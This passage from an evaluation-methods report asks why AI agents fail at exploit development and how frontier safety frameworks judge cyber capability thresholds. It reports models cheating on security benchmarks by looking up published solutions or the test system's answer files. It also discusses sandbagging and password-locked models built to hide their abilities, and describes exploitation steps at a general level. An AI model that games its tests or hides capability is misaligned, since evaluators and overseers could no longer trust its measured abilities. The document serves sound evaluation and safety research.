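Cheating is some evidence against sandbagging, because a model that breaks the rules to get the answer is probably not trying to fail, at least in that run. Every model that AISI checked for cheating on its security tasks sometimes tried it, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

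### Passes gained by cheating

Cheating also creates the opposite error, in which a model passes without showing the skill the test is meant to measure. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their 22 models web access and 23 challenges from Cybench. When the prompt did not mention cheating, the models cheated in 78 of their 210 passes (37%), usually by searching for published solutions or for the answer in the test system's files. GPT-5.4 cheated in eight of its ten passes.

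A strict warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut cheated passes from 78 to 11, while legitimate passes rose from 132 to 174. Some models had apparently cheated on challenges they could have solved properly, so a cheated pass doesn't show whether the model had the skill.

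## Varying model, scaffolding and budget together

Once evaluators have set aside refusals, cheating and impossible tasks, the remaining failures can still come from the model, the scaffolding or the budget. Most of the experiments described so far changed one of these and kept the other two fixed, so their results hold only for those fixed values. A better debugger, for example, may help a model a great deal, but only if the model can interpret its output. To detect such dependencies, evaluators have to run every combination of model, scaffolding and budget on the same bugs, which statisticians call a factorial experiment.

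### What each account predicts

The smallest version of this experiment uses two models, two kinds of scaffolding and two budgets, which makes eight combinations. Each combination attempts every bug several times with the same mitigations enabled, and an automatic grader records the highest rung each run reaches. The table gives the three accounts' predictions for the step from a crash to a primitive when only one factor is changed in a set-up that usually fails.

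| Only change | Missing-skill account | Scaffolding account | Budget account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Large gain | Small gain, because it lacks the same facts | Small gain, unless it needs fewer tokens |
| Better tools and context | Small gain, because the model misreads what they show | Large gain | Small gain, unless they save tokens |
| Longer runs | Small gain, because late turns repeat early mistakes | Small gain, because more context gets lost | Large gain, still rising at the limit |
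| More attempts | The same bugs fail every time | The same bugs fail every time | New bugs succeed on later attempts |

The exceptions in the last column are the reason to run all eight combinations. A stronger model might perform better only because it needs fewer tokens. If so, the weaker model should catch up with the larger budget, and one of the eight combinations tests this.

Running all eight combinations could cost about $700,000 if the larger budget were ten times the smaller one and every run with the larger budget used all of it. This estimate is based on EXPLOITBENCH's prices, at which three runs on each of 41 bugs cost about $25,000 with Claude Mythos Preview and $6,300 with GPT-5.5. Evaluators could save some of this money by extending only the runs that failed at the smaller budget.

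### An invented example

These success rates are invented to show how the results might look.

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% |
| Better model | 20% |
| Better tools | 4% |
| Larger budget | 3% |
| Better model and tools | 30% |
| Better model and larger budget | 35% |
| Better tools and larger budget | 6% |
| All three | 60% |

An evaluator who improves one factor at a time from the baseline finds that a better model raises the success rate by 18 points, better tools by 2 and a larger budget by 1, and would probably conclude that the model was the main cause of failure. Another evaluator starts with all three improvements and sees success fall from 60% to 35% when the better tools are removed. The tools therefore add 2 points on their own and 25 when the model and budget have already been improved. Both measurements are correct, because tools help more when the model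 has the skill and time to use them.

One way to divide the credit is to average each factor's contribution over all six orders in which the improvements could be added, which game theorists call the Shapley value. The tools add 2 points in each of the two orders where they come first, 25 in each of the two where they come last, 10 when they come second after the model, and 3 when they come second after the budget. Their average is about 11.2 points. The model's is about 33.7 and the budget's about 13.2, and the three averages add up to the whole rise of 58 points.

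The average divides the gain fairly among the three improvements, but it doesn't identify a cause. The improvements made separately add a total of only 21 points, and the other 37 appear only when improvements are combined. When factors multiply one another like this, the original failure has no single cause.

Ratios describe these effects more consistently than point differences do. Regardless of the other two factors, the better model multiplies success by 7.5 to 11.7, while the better tools and the larger budget each multiply it by 1.5 to 2. Evaluators should therefore report ratios as well as point differences. However, a ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero, and most public models scored zero on EXPLOITBENCH's upper rungs.

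### EXPLOITBENCH rung by rung

EXPLOITBENCH ran every model both with and without coaching, but did not vary the turn limit. The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which the two models that were strongest at the upper rungs reached each stage.

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 coached | Mythos | Mythos coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the bug | 27 | 32 | 37 | 38 |
| Engine-level primitives | 13 | 22 | 35 | 37 |
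| General primitives | 2 | 1 | 21 | 27 |
| Code execution | 0 | 0 | 18 | 16 |

Without coaching, GPT-5.5 reaches engine-level primitives on 22 fewer bugs than the stronger model, and coaching it reduces that gap by 9. At general primitives the gap is 19 bugs, and coaching does not reduce it. So coaching can partly make up for a weaker model at engine-level primitives, but there is no sign that it does so at general primitives.

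Coaching both models narrows the gap between them from 22 bugs to 15 at engine-level primitives but widens it from 19 to 26 at general primitives. The first gap narrows partly because Mythos had only six bugs left to gain. A score averaged over all 16 capabilities, like the one Epoch AI plots, would mix these opposite effects.

### How much 41 bugs and three runs can support

If coaching made no difference, a bug whose result changed between the two arms would be equally likely to change in either direction. GPT-5.5 had a net gain of nine engine-level bugs with coaching. A difference at least this large would occur by chance 0.4% of the time if GPT-5.5 lost none of its original 13 bugs, and 4.9% of the time if it lost four. If it lost five, the gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level. A third-party upload of ExploitBench results gives grades by bug and by run, the kind of data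 needed to count the lost bugs.

GPT-5.5 had the largest gain of the nine models, so its gain is probably partly luck. After a standard correction for nine comparisons, the gain is significant only if the coached model still solved every bug it had solved without coaching. The similar rise with Codex, from 13 bugs to 20, makes luck a less likely explanation. But even if coaching lost no bugs, a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from 4 bugs to 14, so coaching may have closed between a fifth and nearly two-thirds of the gap.

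The result for general primitives is firmer. With coaching, GPT-5.5 succeeded on one of 41 bugs, so the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 11%, or four or five bugs in a set this size. Mythos succeeded on 21 without coaching. This kind of coaching, within 300 turns, almost certainly can't close most of that gap.

Lee and Brumley report that if a model built engine-level primitives for a bug at all, it did so in about 60% to 80% of its runs on that bug. Three runs are usually enough to reveal an ability that reliable, but can easily miss a rarer one. GPT-5.5 reached general primitives in only two runs, on two different bugs, so the drop from two bugs to one with coaching is not evidence that coaching had an effect.

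The evidence that the gap widens at general primitives is only suggestive. Mythos's rise from 21 bugs to 27 with coaching is significant at the 5% level only if the coached runs still succeeded on all of the original 21. Detecting a difference between two models' gains takes roughly twice as many bugs as detecting a single gain of the same size, because the errors in both gains add up.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested whether telling coding agents how many tokens they had left changed their success rate. Its researchers calculated in advance how many runs they needed for at least an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. They ran 136 tasks four times each, or 544 runs per condition, and measured the effect to within 3.5 points. By comparison, EXPLOITBENCH had 123 runs per condition.

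### Studies that cross two factors

The best evidence on how model and budget combine for memory bugs comes from *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers crashes and repairs but not exploits. Agents received the source code of real projects and had to find a memory bug, trigger it and repair it. With the same scaffolding, raising the time limit from 30 to 90 minutes increased Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 13.9% to 34.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 9.6% to 10.6%. Sonnet had a $10 spending limit and Opus had none, but Sonnet had gained almost nothing between $5 and $10, so its limit probably mattered little.

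An evaluator who tested only Sonnet would have concluded that longer runs did not help on these tasks. The paper describes diminishing returns from extra time overall, but Opus gained more between 60 and 90 minutes than between 30 and 60.

Shi and colleagues also gave both models a second attempt with a summary of what had gone wrong in the first. Opus rose from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet from 10.6% to 15.4%. Opus gained more in percentage points, but Sonnet gained more relative to its starting score, so which model the feedback helped more depends on how the gain is measured.

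Two improvements can also substitute for each other instead of multiplying. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested office-work agents with two additions to their scaffolding, separately and together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, either addition alone raised success from near zero to roughly 55% to 60%, and adding the other helped little. For the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the combined gain was roughly the sum of the separate gains. Removing one addition at a time from Pro's full system would have made both look nearly worthless. The experiments that remove parts of exploit-building systems one by one could underrate those parts in the same way.

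The effects of scaffolding and budget are hard to separate because most additions to the scaffolding use tokens. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared web agents that had extra memory and planning modules with a plain agent that used a similar token budget for more actions. On one of the two benchmarks, the plain agent had the best average success rate with all three models tested. Before attributing a gain to a new module, evaluators should check how well the old agent performs with the same token budget.

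Removing a tool can raise token use without lowering success. In the joint exercise by government institutes, Seah and colleagues took away the agents' Python tool, and the agents ran Python from the command line instead. Removing individual tools had no significant effect on success, but on the easier benchmark one model's token use rose about thirteenfold. A much tighter token limit would have turned some of those successes into failures, making the loss of the tool look serious. Seah and colleagues varied tools and tokens separately, so they could not measure this directly.

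Researchers disagree about whether weaker models need more scaffolding. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against test networks, says that simpler scaffolding replaced complex designs as models improved, but that smaller models still benefit from the added structure. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that on one software task, elaborate scaffolding was most wasteful for the smallest model. Neither result is about exploits, and none of these studies varies model, scaffolding and budget together on the step from a crash to an exploit primitive.

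### Safeguards against unfair tuning

A combined experiment is fair only if evaluators put comparable work into each combination. If they spend a month adapting the tools to one model and an afternoon on the other, the apparent difference between the models will partly reflect that unequal effort. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, sets standards for this work across the institute's teams. Researchers following it establish a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent test data from leaking into development. They also report experiments that failed to improve performance, so that colleagues don't repeat them and the successes don't give a false picture.

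Preventing leakage requires tuning the agent on some bugs and measuring it on others. An agent whose prompts a team has rewritten 20 times to suit 41 bugs will do better on those bugs than on new ones. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, cites AISI's protocol and calls tuning and measuring on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests two to five tasks for first exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final measurement, with no overlap.

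For EXPLOITBENCH, that split would leave only 8 to 12 bugs for the final measurement, far too few to compare eight combinations. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more. It would be better to tune on other V8 bugs and keep all 41 EXPLOITBENCH bugs for measurement, after checking that the two sets don't overlap.

Models can receive equal tuning effort without having identical prompts. NAAIMES advises grading every model the same way but letting prompts and settings suit each model when the aim is to find out what it can do. A fair rule would give each model the same number of tuning rounds and the same token allowance for them. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, avoids having to equalize tuning by using one shared agent that isn't tuned for any of the interfaces it compares.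 This approach is fair, but it measures untuned performance.

Unequal effort in prompting different models is easy to overlook. In the joint exercise, the testers selected prompt variations by trying them on one model, then used those on both. Neither model improved, so the imbalance did little harm. Lee and Brumley gave every model the same nudges and describe coaching as a test of sensitivity, not a strategy optimised for each model. GPT-5.5 might therefore do better at general primitives with coaching designed for it.

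In the study on telling agents their budget, the control group received a meaningless log message in place of the budget notice, so any difference had to come from the notice's content rather than the interruption. A coached arm could use the same control to show whether a nudge works through its advice or just by prompting the agent to continue.

### Choosing the unit of the budget

Every way of limiting a run puts some models or tools at a disadvantage.

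| Limit | Whom it disadvantages |
|---|---|
| Turns | Models that do little in each turn, and tools that need many short commands, such as debuggers |
| Tokens | Models that reason at length, and scaffolding that reads whole files into the context |
| Time | Models whose provider is slow |
| Cost | Models with a high price per token |

Token limits can badly distort a comparison of scaffolds. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, the same small model completed the same task with 17,416 tokens in one scaffold and 2,418,828 in another, 139 times as many. With a limit of 2 million tokens, the second run would have counted as a failure.

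Time limits can be even more arbitrary. Mythos took about 125 minutes on average to reach its first general primitive on EXPLOITBENCH, so a two-hour limit like ExploitGym's would have ruled out many of its successes. GPT-5.5 reached one in two runs, and the published mean and standard deviation imply that one run took about 47 minutes and the other nearly 15 hours. The runs took roughly 150 and 210 turns, so most of the extra time probably came from a slow or overloaded service.

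Cost limits can change which model comes first. On *CyberGym-E2E*, with a limit of $10 per task, Gemini 3 Pro led with 22.6% and Opus 4.5 came third with 19.2%. More than half of Opus's runs hit the limit, and without it Opus scored 34.1%. The researchers did not lift the limit for the other models, so comparing that score with theirs favours Opus. Cost also depends on factors unrelated to ability. Lee and Brumley halved their costs without changing the scores by connecting directly to the providers, which let them reuse stored context.

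A cost limit makes sense for estimating what an attacker with a given sum could do. To separate the three accounts, evaluators should set generous limits, record all four units, and then calculate how many runs would have succeeded under any smaller limit. Seah and colleagues did this for token limits from 10,000 to 5 million. This method can't show what would happen above the highest limit tested, or how the agent would have performed if it had known its limit was smaller.

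*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) doubled the agent's actual limit from 115,000 output tokens to 230,000 but left the old figure in the task description, and success on two tasks rose from one run in eight to four in four. At the smaller limit, one model had passed only 1 of 48 runs, and 26 had ended with the empty template it started from. A second model, which needed two machines to run, did no better at that limit. Evaluators who compared models only under such a tight limit could easily conclude that the choice of model made no difference.

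## Giving the agent the step it failed

Testing every combination of model, scaffolding and budget takes many runs. An evaluator can do fewer by focusing on one step where the agent failed. The evaluator gives the agent what it lacked at that step, or removes the need for it, and checks whether the agent can do the rest. If an agent that never obtained an address leak finishes the exploit when given an address, then obtaining the leak was the obstacle and the agent could do the later steps.

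Such a result shows which step the agent failed, but missing skill, weak scaffolding or too little elicitation could each still explain why it missed the leak. How much the experiment reveals about the cause depends on exactly what the evaluator gives the agent.

### Hints from an expert

The Linux kernel exploit described in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* shows that a successful hint can be hard to interpret. The bug was a double free, in which the kernel releases the same piece of memory twice. The agent worked out the cause of the crash by itself in several hours. Although the researchers had also prepared a collection of public and private exploitation techniques for it, the agent still needed expert help at two points.

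One obstacle was a kernel safety check that detected the second release and ended the process before the agent could exploit the bug. The agent tried for two days to get around the check and kept failing. An expert then read the code and found a way around it using an unrelated part of the kernel.

The other obstacle was the allocator. The agent kept choosing unsuitable objects until the researchers explained the allocator's state and told it which kind of object to use. With this help, the agent completed the exploit on a modern Linux system with address randomization and other mitigations enabled.

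Getting around the safety check required a judgment that the model failed to make. A debugger could have shown why the process ended, but not that an unrelated part of the kernel offered a solution. A small budget also probably doesn't explain the failure after two days of work, although a fresh attempt might have gone differently.

The help with the allocator is harder to classify, because it combined a fact that a tool could list (where the kernel stores each kind of object) with a judgment about which object to choose. The researchers supplied both, so nobody knows whether the fact alone would have been enough. At least one of the agent's unsuitable choices relied on an arrangement that newer kernels have changed, so the model's knowledge may have been out of date. A current reference document could fix that.

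An evaluator could separate these possibilities by saving the agent's state at the point of failure and continuing from there several times, with a different hint each time:

1. A neutral message that asks the agent to review its work and continue.
2. The fact alone, such as a list of which objects the kernel stores together.
3. The fact and the general rule for using it.
4. The choice itself.

If the agent succeeds after the neutral message, it needed only another try. If it succeeds when given the fact alone, weak scaffolding explains that failure. If it also needs the rule, that suggests it lacked knowledge, which a written guide could supply. If it has to be given the choice itself, it could not draw the conclusion even from the fact and the rule together, which is the best evidence for missing skill.

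The main confound is that a hint also shortens the search. If there are ten plausible objects and the agent can test each, naming the right one saves it up to nine failed tests. A larger budget might have had the same effect, so some of the continued runs should get extra turns instead of a hint.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a rule for deciding when a hint goes too far. Under this rule, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively provides the capability. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not give it a French-English dictionary. By the same rule, the kernel agent deserves credit for the steps it completed after the hints, but not for choosing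 the object.

The kernel case also had no control group. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reports a small hint experiment that included one. GPT-5.6 Sol had to predict the output of 12 difficult programs without running them, three times each. In one condition it also received a true statement about how the program's values relate to each other that did not reveal the answer. It was right 24 times out of 36 without the hint and 26 times with it. When the researchers also asked for a visible explanation, it was right 24 times in both conditions. A pilot this small could easily miss a gain of 20 percentage points, but the result is a reason not to assume that a true and relevant fact will help.

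### Easier conditions

Evaluators can also remove the need for a step. With address randomization off, an agent doesn't have to leak an address, and with V8's sandbox off, it doesn't have to escape the sandbox. Wang and colleagues put such steps back on ExploitGym by repeating the solved tasks with the mitigations on. The table gives the number of exploits before and after this change, by type of target.

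| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The other four models had 38 exploits between them with the mitigations off and none with them on.

Some of this drop is probably chance, since each task had only one attempt in each condition. Wang and colleagues could have measured this by repeating the solved tasks with the mitigations still off, but they did not. Lee and Brumley's results on engine-level primitives allow a rough estimate. On bugs where a model built one at least once, it succeeded in about 60% to 80% of its runs. If Mythos is equally consistent on ExploitGym, it would have repeated only 64 to 86 of its 107 exploits in ordinary programs and 23 to 30 of its 38 in V8. The fall from 107 to 25 in ordinary programs is far too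 large for chance alone, so the added stages stopped Mythos on many bugs it could otherwise exploit. In V8, though, chance could account for 8 to 15 of the 21 lost exploits.

The re-runs also changed two mitigations at once. In V8, Wang and colleagues turned on both address randomization and the sandbox. In ordinary programs, they combined randomization with stack canaries, secret values used to detect when part of the stack has been overwritten. A mitigation can make a bug impossible to exploit, and then we can't learn anything about the agent from its failure. This is a particular problem in the kernel, where one of the two settings limits how much of the kernel an ordinary program can reach, so some of the agents may no longer have been able to reach the faulty code. ExploitGym lets testers switch each mitigation separately, so they could measure how much each one reduces the agents' success.

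Even a clean measurement of that effect would not show why Mythos failed. Its successful runs took 55 minutes on average with the mitigations off. If the two-hour limit also applied to the re-runs, Mythos had about an hour for the extra stages, and it may have failed some tasks because it ran out of time. Repeating the failed tasks with a six-hour limit would test this.

Weak scaffolding is a less convincing explanation for failures to leak addresses than for failures at most other steps. An agent can use a debugger to read addresses in its own copy of the program, but the exploit has to work on a separate target with different addresses. Better tools may show the agent where to look for a leak, but the exploit still has to obtain the address from that target.

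The difference between models somewhat supports the missing-skill account. Mythos kept 45% of its V8 exploits and GPT-5.5 kept 11%. This gap is unlikely to be chance, and it fits the two models' results at the sandbox on EXPLOITBENCH. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models started with different sets of solved bugs and Mythos had an extra file of instructions. In the kernel, GPT-5.5 kept the larger share, but the numbers are too small to mean much.

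A more precise experiment would leave the mitigations on and supply only one missing item, such as a correct address at the start of each attempt. If success returned to the level without randomization, the agent's only difficulty was finding the leak, but if it stayed low, the agent was also failing at a later stage. An address would probably not have been enough for the V8 exploit that GPT-5.4 built from a debug-only crash. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences back on, randomization hid the addresses the exploit needed, and the sandboxes also blocked its later steps.

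### Testing memory reasoning by itself

According to the narrow missing-skill account, models can't track memory well enough. An evaluator could test this most directly by showing a model a short program and a list of the memory the program requests and releases, then asking which objects end up next to each other. In another condition, the model would also see a debugger's picture of memory partway through the program's run. The question must then be about a later point in the run, or the model could just copy the answer from the picture.

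A model that still answers incorrectly when given the picture probably lacks the skill. A large improvement would favour the scaffolding explanation if it came from the picture, or the budget explanation if it came from more time to think.

No recent study has run exactly this test, but Chen and colleagues came close with ordinary programs. They gave models 400 cases based on Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests, and did not let them run any code. The models had to work out the program's final output for an input that led to a short run, its final output for an input that led to a longer run, or the values of certain variables during or just after a loop. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models at high reasoning settings.

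| Model | Output, short run | Output, longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

The three models differ much more on questions about intermediate values than on questions about the outputs of short runs. Exploit developers rely heavily on intermediate values, so this mildly supports the missing-skill account. A test that asked only about short runs would have made the models look nearly equal.

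But the amount of reasoning mattered even more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on values inside the loop with reasoning at its minimum and 65.5% with it set to high. Across the three models Chen and colleagues tested both ways, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 33 to 55 points. A model that appears unable to track a program's state may just need more tokens to do it, as the budget account predicts. However, the settings may change more than the number of tokens, and the researchers could not measure how many each model used.

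It is also unclear whether the errors come from having too much to keep track of. If they did, errors should become more common as a program runs longer or holds more data. Chen and colleagues found no clear sign of either after adjusting for question type, program set and model. Errors were more common when the same program was given the longer-running input, but that input also changed the values and the path through the code.

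In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) look at memory more directly. They gave four models 64 pairs of C functions. One function in each pair had a use-after-free bug, in which the program uses memory it has already released, and the other was the repaired version. The models were right 46% to 60% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. They named the correct type of bug in only 3% to 16% of the faulty functions.

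GPT-5.5 exploited 120 bugs on ExploitGym despite scoring only 60% on this test. Hu and colleagues showed each model only an extract of the code and did not let it run anything. In 19% to 34% of the answers, the model made claims it could not have checked, for example about what a function outside the extract does. An agent with the whole project and a working copy of the program could check them. So a model that tracks memory poorly when it can only read code may still build exploits when it can test its guesses, which fits the scaffolding account better.

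The study also shows that a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Security experts who read the explanations found made-up or uncheckable claims behind about 60% of the correct verdicts. Hu and colleagues therefore have the model fill in a structured record of every pointer, release and later use, and they check each entry against the code. A test of exploit-related memory could use the same kind of record to find where the model's account first goes wrong.

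Other studies test related skills. *CodeSense* (2025) tested 14 models on code from real projects, including whether two pointers refer to the same memory, and found C generally harder for them than Java or Python. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) includes tasks that require a system to check the memory safety of programs with linked structures and overlapping pointers. *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025) asked models to predict which statements hold in the internal form of code that compilers work on. None of these studies tests whether a model can predict how memory will be arranged after a series of requests and releases, which an agent must know to build many primitives. A search of recent papers found no test of this skill.

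Even a good test of this kind might not predict success on whole exploits. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with Meta's Code World Model, in which researchers trained a small model on step-by-step records of running Python programs. Its accuracy at predicting the output of short functions rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its success rate at repairing real software stayed at about 18%. Either the model already tracked programs well enough for the repairs, or something else limited its repairs. A memory test should likewise check whether training that improves a model's predictions about memory also improves its exploits. If it doesn't, memory tracking was probably not the main obstacle.

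### Fine-tuning as a test of latent ability

A model may have an ability that no one has found the right prompt for, and fine-tuning is one way to look for it. If the model succeeds after training on a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already, because a few examples can't teach much. That would count against the missing-skill explanation. If it needs thousands of examples, the training probably taught it something new, which would fit that explanation.

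Greenblatt and colleagues tested the first half of this reasoning on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so they knew the ability was there. They then tried to bring it out by fine-tuning the model without the password.

On programming and mathematics problems, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models needed a few hundred examples. Since these models certainly had the ability, needing many examples is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

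When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good examples to train on, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. This often worked for programming, but it worked much less well for mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so bad that there was little to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used a stronger method of hiding abilities. Prompting alone could still bring out the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. Both studies suggest that evaluators who have tried only prompts should be slow to conclude that a model lacks an ability.

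The test is harder to apply to exploit building than to these tasks. A worked answer to a programming problem is short, while a successful exploit run can take 200 turns and include expert knowledge at many of them. Even one such example could teach a model a technique it didn't know. It could also teach the model to keep going after a setback, and its success would then be weak evidence of skill with memory corruption.

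As a control, evaluators could give the same examples to a weaker model that they believe lacks the ability. If it improves just as much, the examples are probably teaching the skill. Evaluators could also train on one type of bug, such as WebAssembly bugs, and test on another, such as compiler bugs. An improvement that carries over is more likely to come from something the model already had, or from better persistence, than from a technique in the examples.

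Another problem with reinforcement learning is that agents rarely succeed at these steps. In one method, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each time collecting 640 answers and training the model on the best 64. GPT-5.5 reached a general primitive in 2 of its 123 uncoached EXPLOITBENCH runs. A round of 640 such runs would cost about $33,000 and, at that rate, produce about ten successes. Rewarding progress on the lower rungs would give the model more to learn from, but the training would then be more likely to teach the skill rather than elicit it.

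The largest gap in the evidence is that these experiments tested only abilities the models already had. They show that training can often bring out a hidden ability quickly, but not how quickly it can teach a missing one. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many training examples would indicate that a model had learned a new ability rather than revealed a latent one. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their locked models may be unusually easy to unlock, because they had first trained most of them to do the hidden task well. A model that has never built a general primitive has had no such preparation, so any latent ability it has may take much more training to bring out.

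## What each account implies for a capability threshold

A developer about to release a model has to decide whether an agent's failure to build exploits means the model is below a capability threshold, and how long that judgment will hold. Both answers depend on whether the agent failed because of missing skill, weak scaffolding or a small budget, but the developer can seldom wait for the experiments that would distinguish these causes.

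### How OpenAI words its cyber thresholds

The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels for cybersecurity, were central to several such decisions in 2026. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (those with decent defences) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Before OpenAI releases such a model, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

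A model with tools reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for them, called zero-day exploits, without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well as before release, and it has committed to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

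EXPLOITBENCH and ExploitGym test narrower abilities than either threshold describes. Both start from known bugs, and EXPLOITBENCH also supplies the patch and covers only one program. A perfect score doesn't prove that a model is Critical, because the model may be unable to find bugs or attack other software. A low score is better evidence that a model falls short, since an agent that can't exploit a bug when given the patch probably can't without it. But a real attacker's agent can choose which bug to exploit, and ExploitGym's official score gives no credit for exploiting a different bug from the one assigned.

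### The effort OpenAI promises before it trusts a failure

OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get the AI to do. Its evaluators therefore use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. They also match their methods to the access attackers will have. If OpenAI planned to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), evaluators would fine-tune it, because anyone with the weights can do the same. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and commits to reassessing as techniques improve.

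These duties cover refusals and scaffolding well, but they are vague about budget. OpenAI's section on measuring capabilities sets no minimum number of attempts, tokens or dollars. The highest settings would normally include the longest reasoning, but an evaluator could use them for only one attempt.

A low score can also get less scrutiny than a high one. OpenAI sets score levels for its automated tests in advance to indicate when a model may have crossed a capability threshold. If a model stays below them, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that its capability is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. The group can ask for expert testing but doesn't have to. An agent that scored low because of a poor scaffold could therefore pass without an expert examining why it failed.

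### Other frameworks and the law

Other developers' frameworks similarly depend on failed tests. Google DeepMind defines the level of capability at which misuse could occur and ties it to a measurable score, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The company introduces safeguards only if its tests detect the capability, so if the tests miss it, the company releases the model without those safeguards.

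Many of the thresholds are also loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The words "many" and "hardened" in OpenAI's Critical threshold leave similar room for judgment.

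These frameworks now have some legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer might be in breach if it promised to use the best available scaffolds and then tested with a poor one.

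OpenAI wrote a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The newer document lists tests of the model, monitoring after release and experience with other deployed models among the sources for a risk assessment. The last two could reveal a scaffold or a way of using the model that evaluators had missed, though only after people had begun to use it.

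### Why a failure needs an argument

An agent that builds a working exploit under proper checks can build that exploit, even if it failed in 99 other runs or would have done worse with a different scaffold. Evaluators don't have to consider what might have happened with other tools, but they still have to rule out cheating and a memorised solution. They also need more evidence to conclude from one exploit that the agent can exploit "many hardened systems".

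A failure supports only a claim about the set-up that produced it. To conclude that the model is below a threshold, the developer has to extend the claim to every scaffold, budget and prompt that an attacker might reasonably use. Developers can make this extension in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An inability safety case rests on the claim that the model can't cause the harm in question. For exploit development, it needs four supporting claims:

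1. **Threat.** To cause the harm, an agent would have to do a certain kind of work, such as turning new bugs in hardened software into exploits.
2. **Proxy.** An agent able to do that work would score above a certain level on the tests.
3. **Measurement.** The agent scored below that level, even though evaluators put in at least as much effort as an attacker would.
4. **Duration.** The result will remain true for as long as people can use the model.

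The claim that the evaluation measured the model's full capability is strongest if the model lacks the skill, because extra effort would then have changed little. Weak scaffolding undermines that claim, because a better scaffold may already exist, and also the claim that the result will hold after release, because a better scaffold may appear later. A small budget undermines the first claim whenever an attacker can afford more runs than the evaluator paid for.

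The proxy claim can fail for other reasons. If a test includes many bugs that nobody could exploit, a capable agent may score low. An attacker who can choose from thousands of bugs may need only the easiest one, while an average score gives the hardest bug equal weight.

When a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm, it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent the harm. Shah and colleagues propose testing those safeguards with teams that try to break them and that get extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may work much harder than they do. The same approach would strengthen an argument that a model is unable to cause harm. Evaluators could give the agent the patch, turn off some mitigations and supply a few hints. If it still failed, they would have some margin against attackers who try harder than they did.

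### If the model lacks the skill

A developer has the firmest grounds for judging a model below the threshold if its agents fail because the model lacks the skill. That judgment should hold until someone trains the model further or replaces it, and a developer that hosts the model on its own servers controls both.

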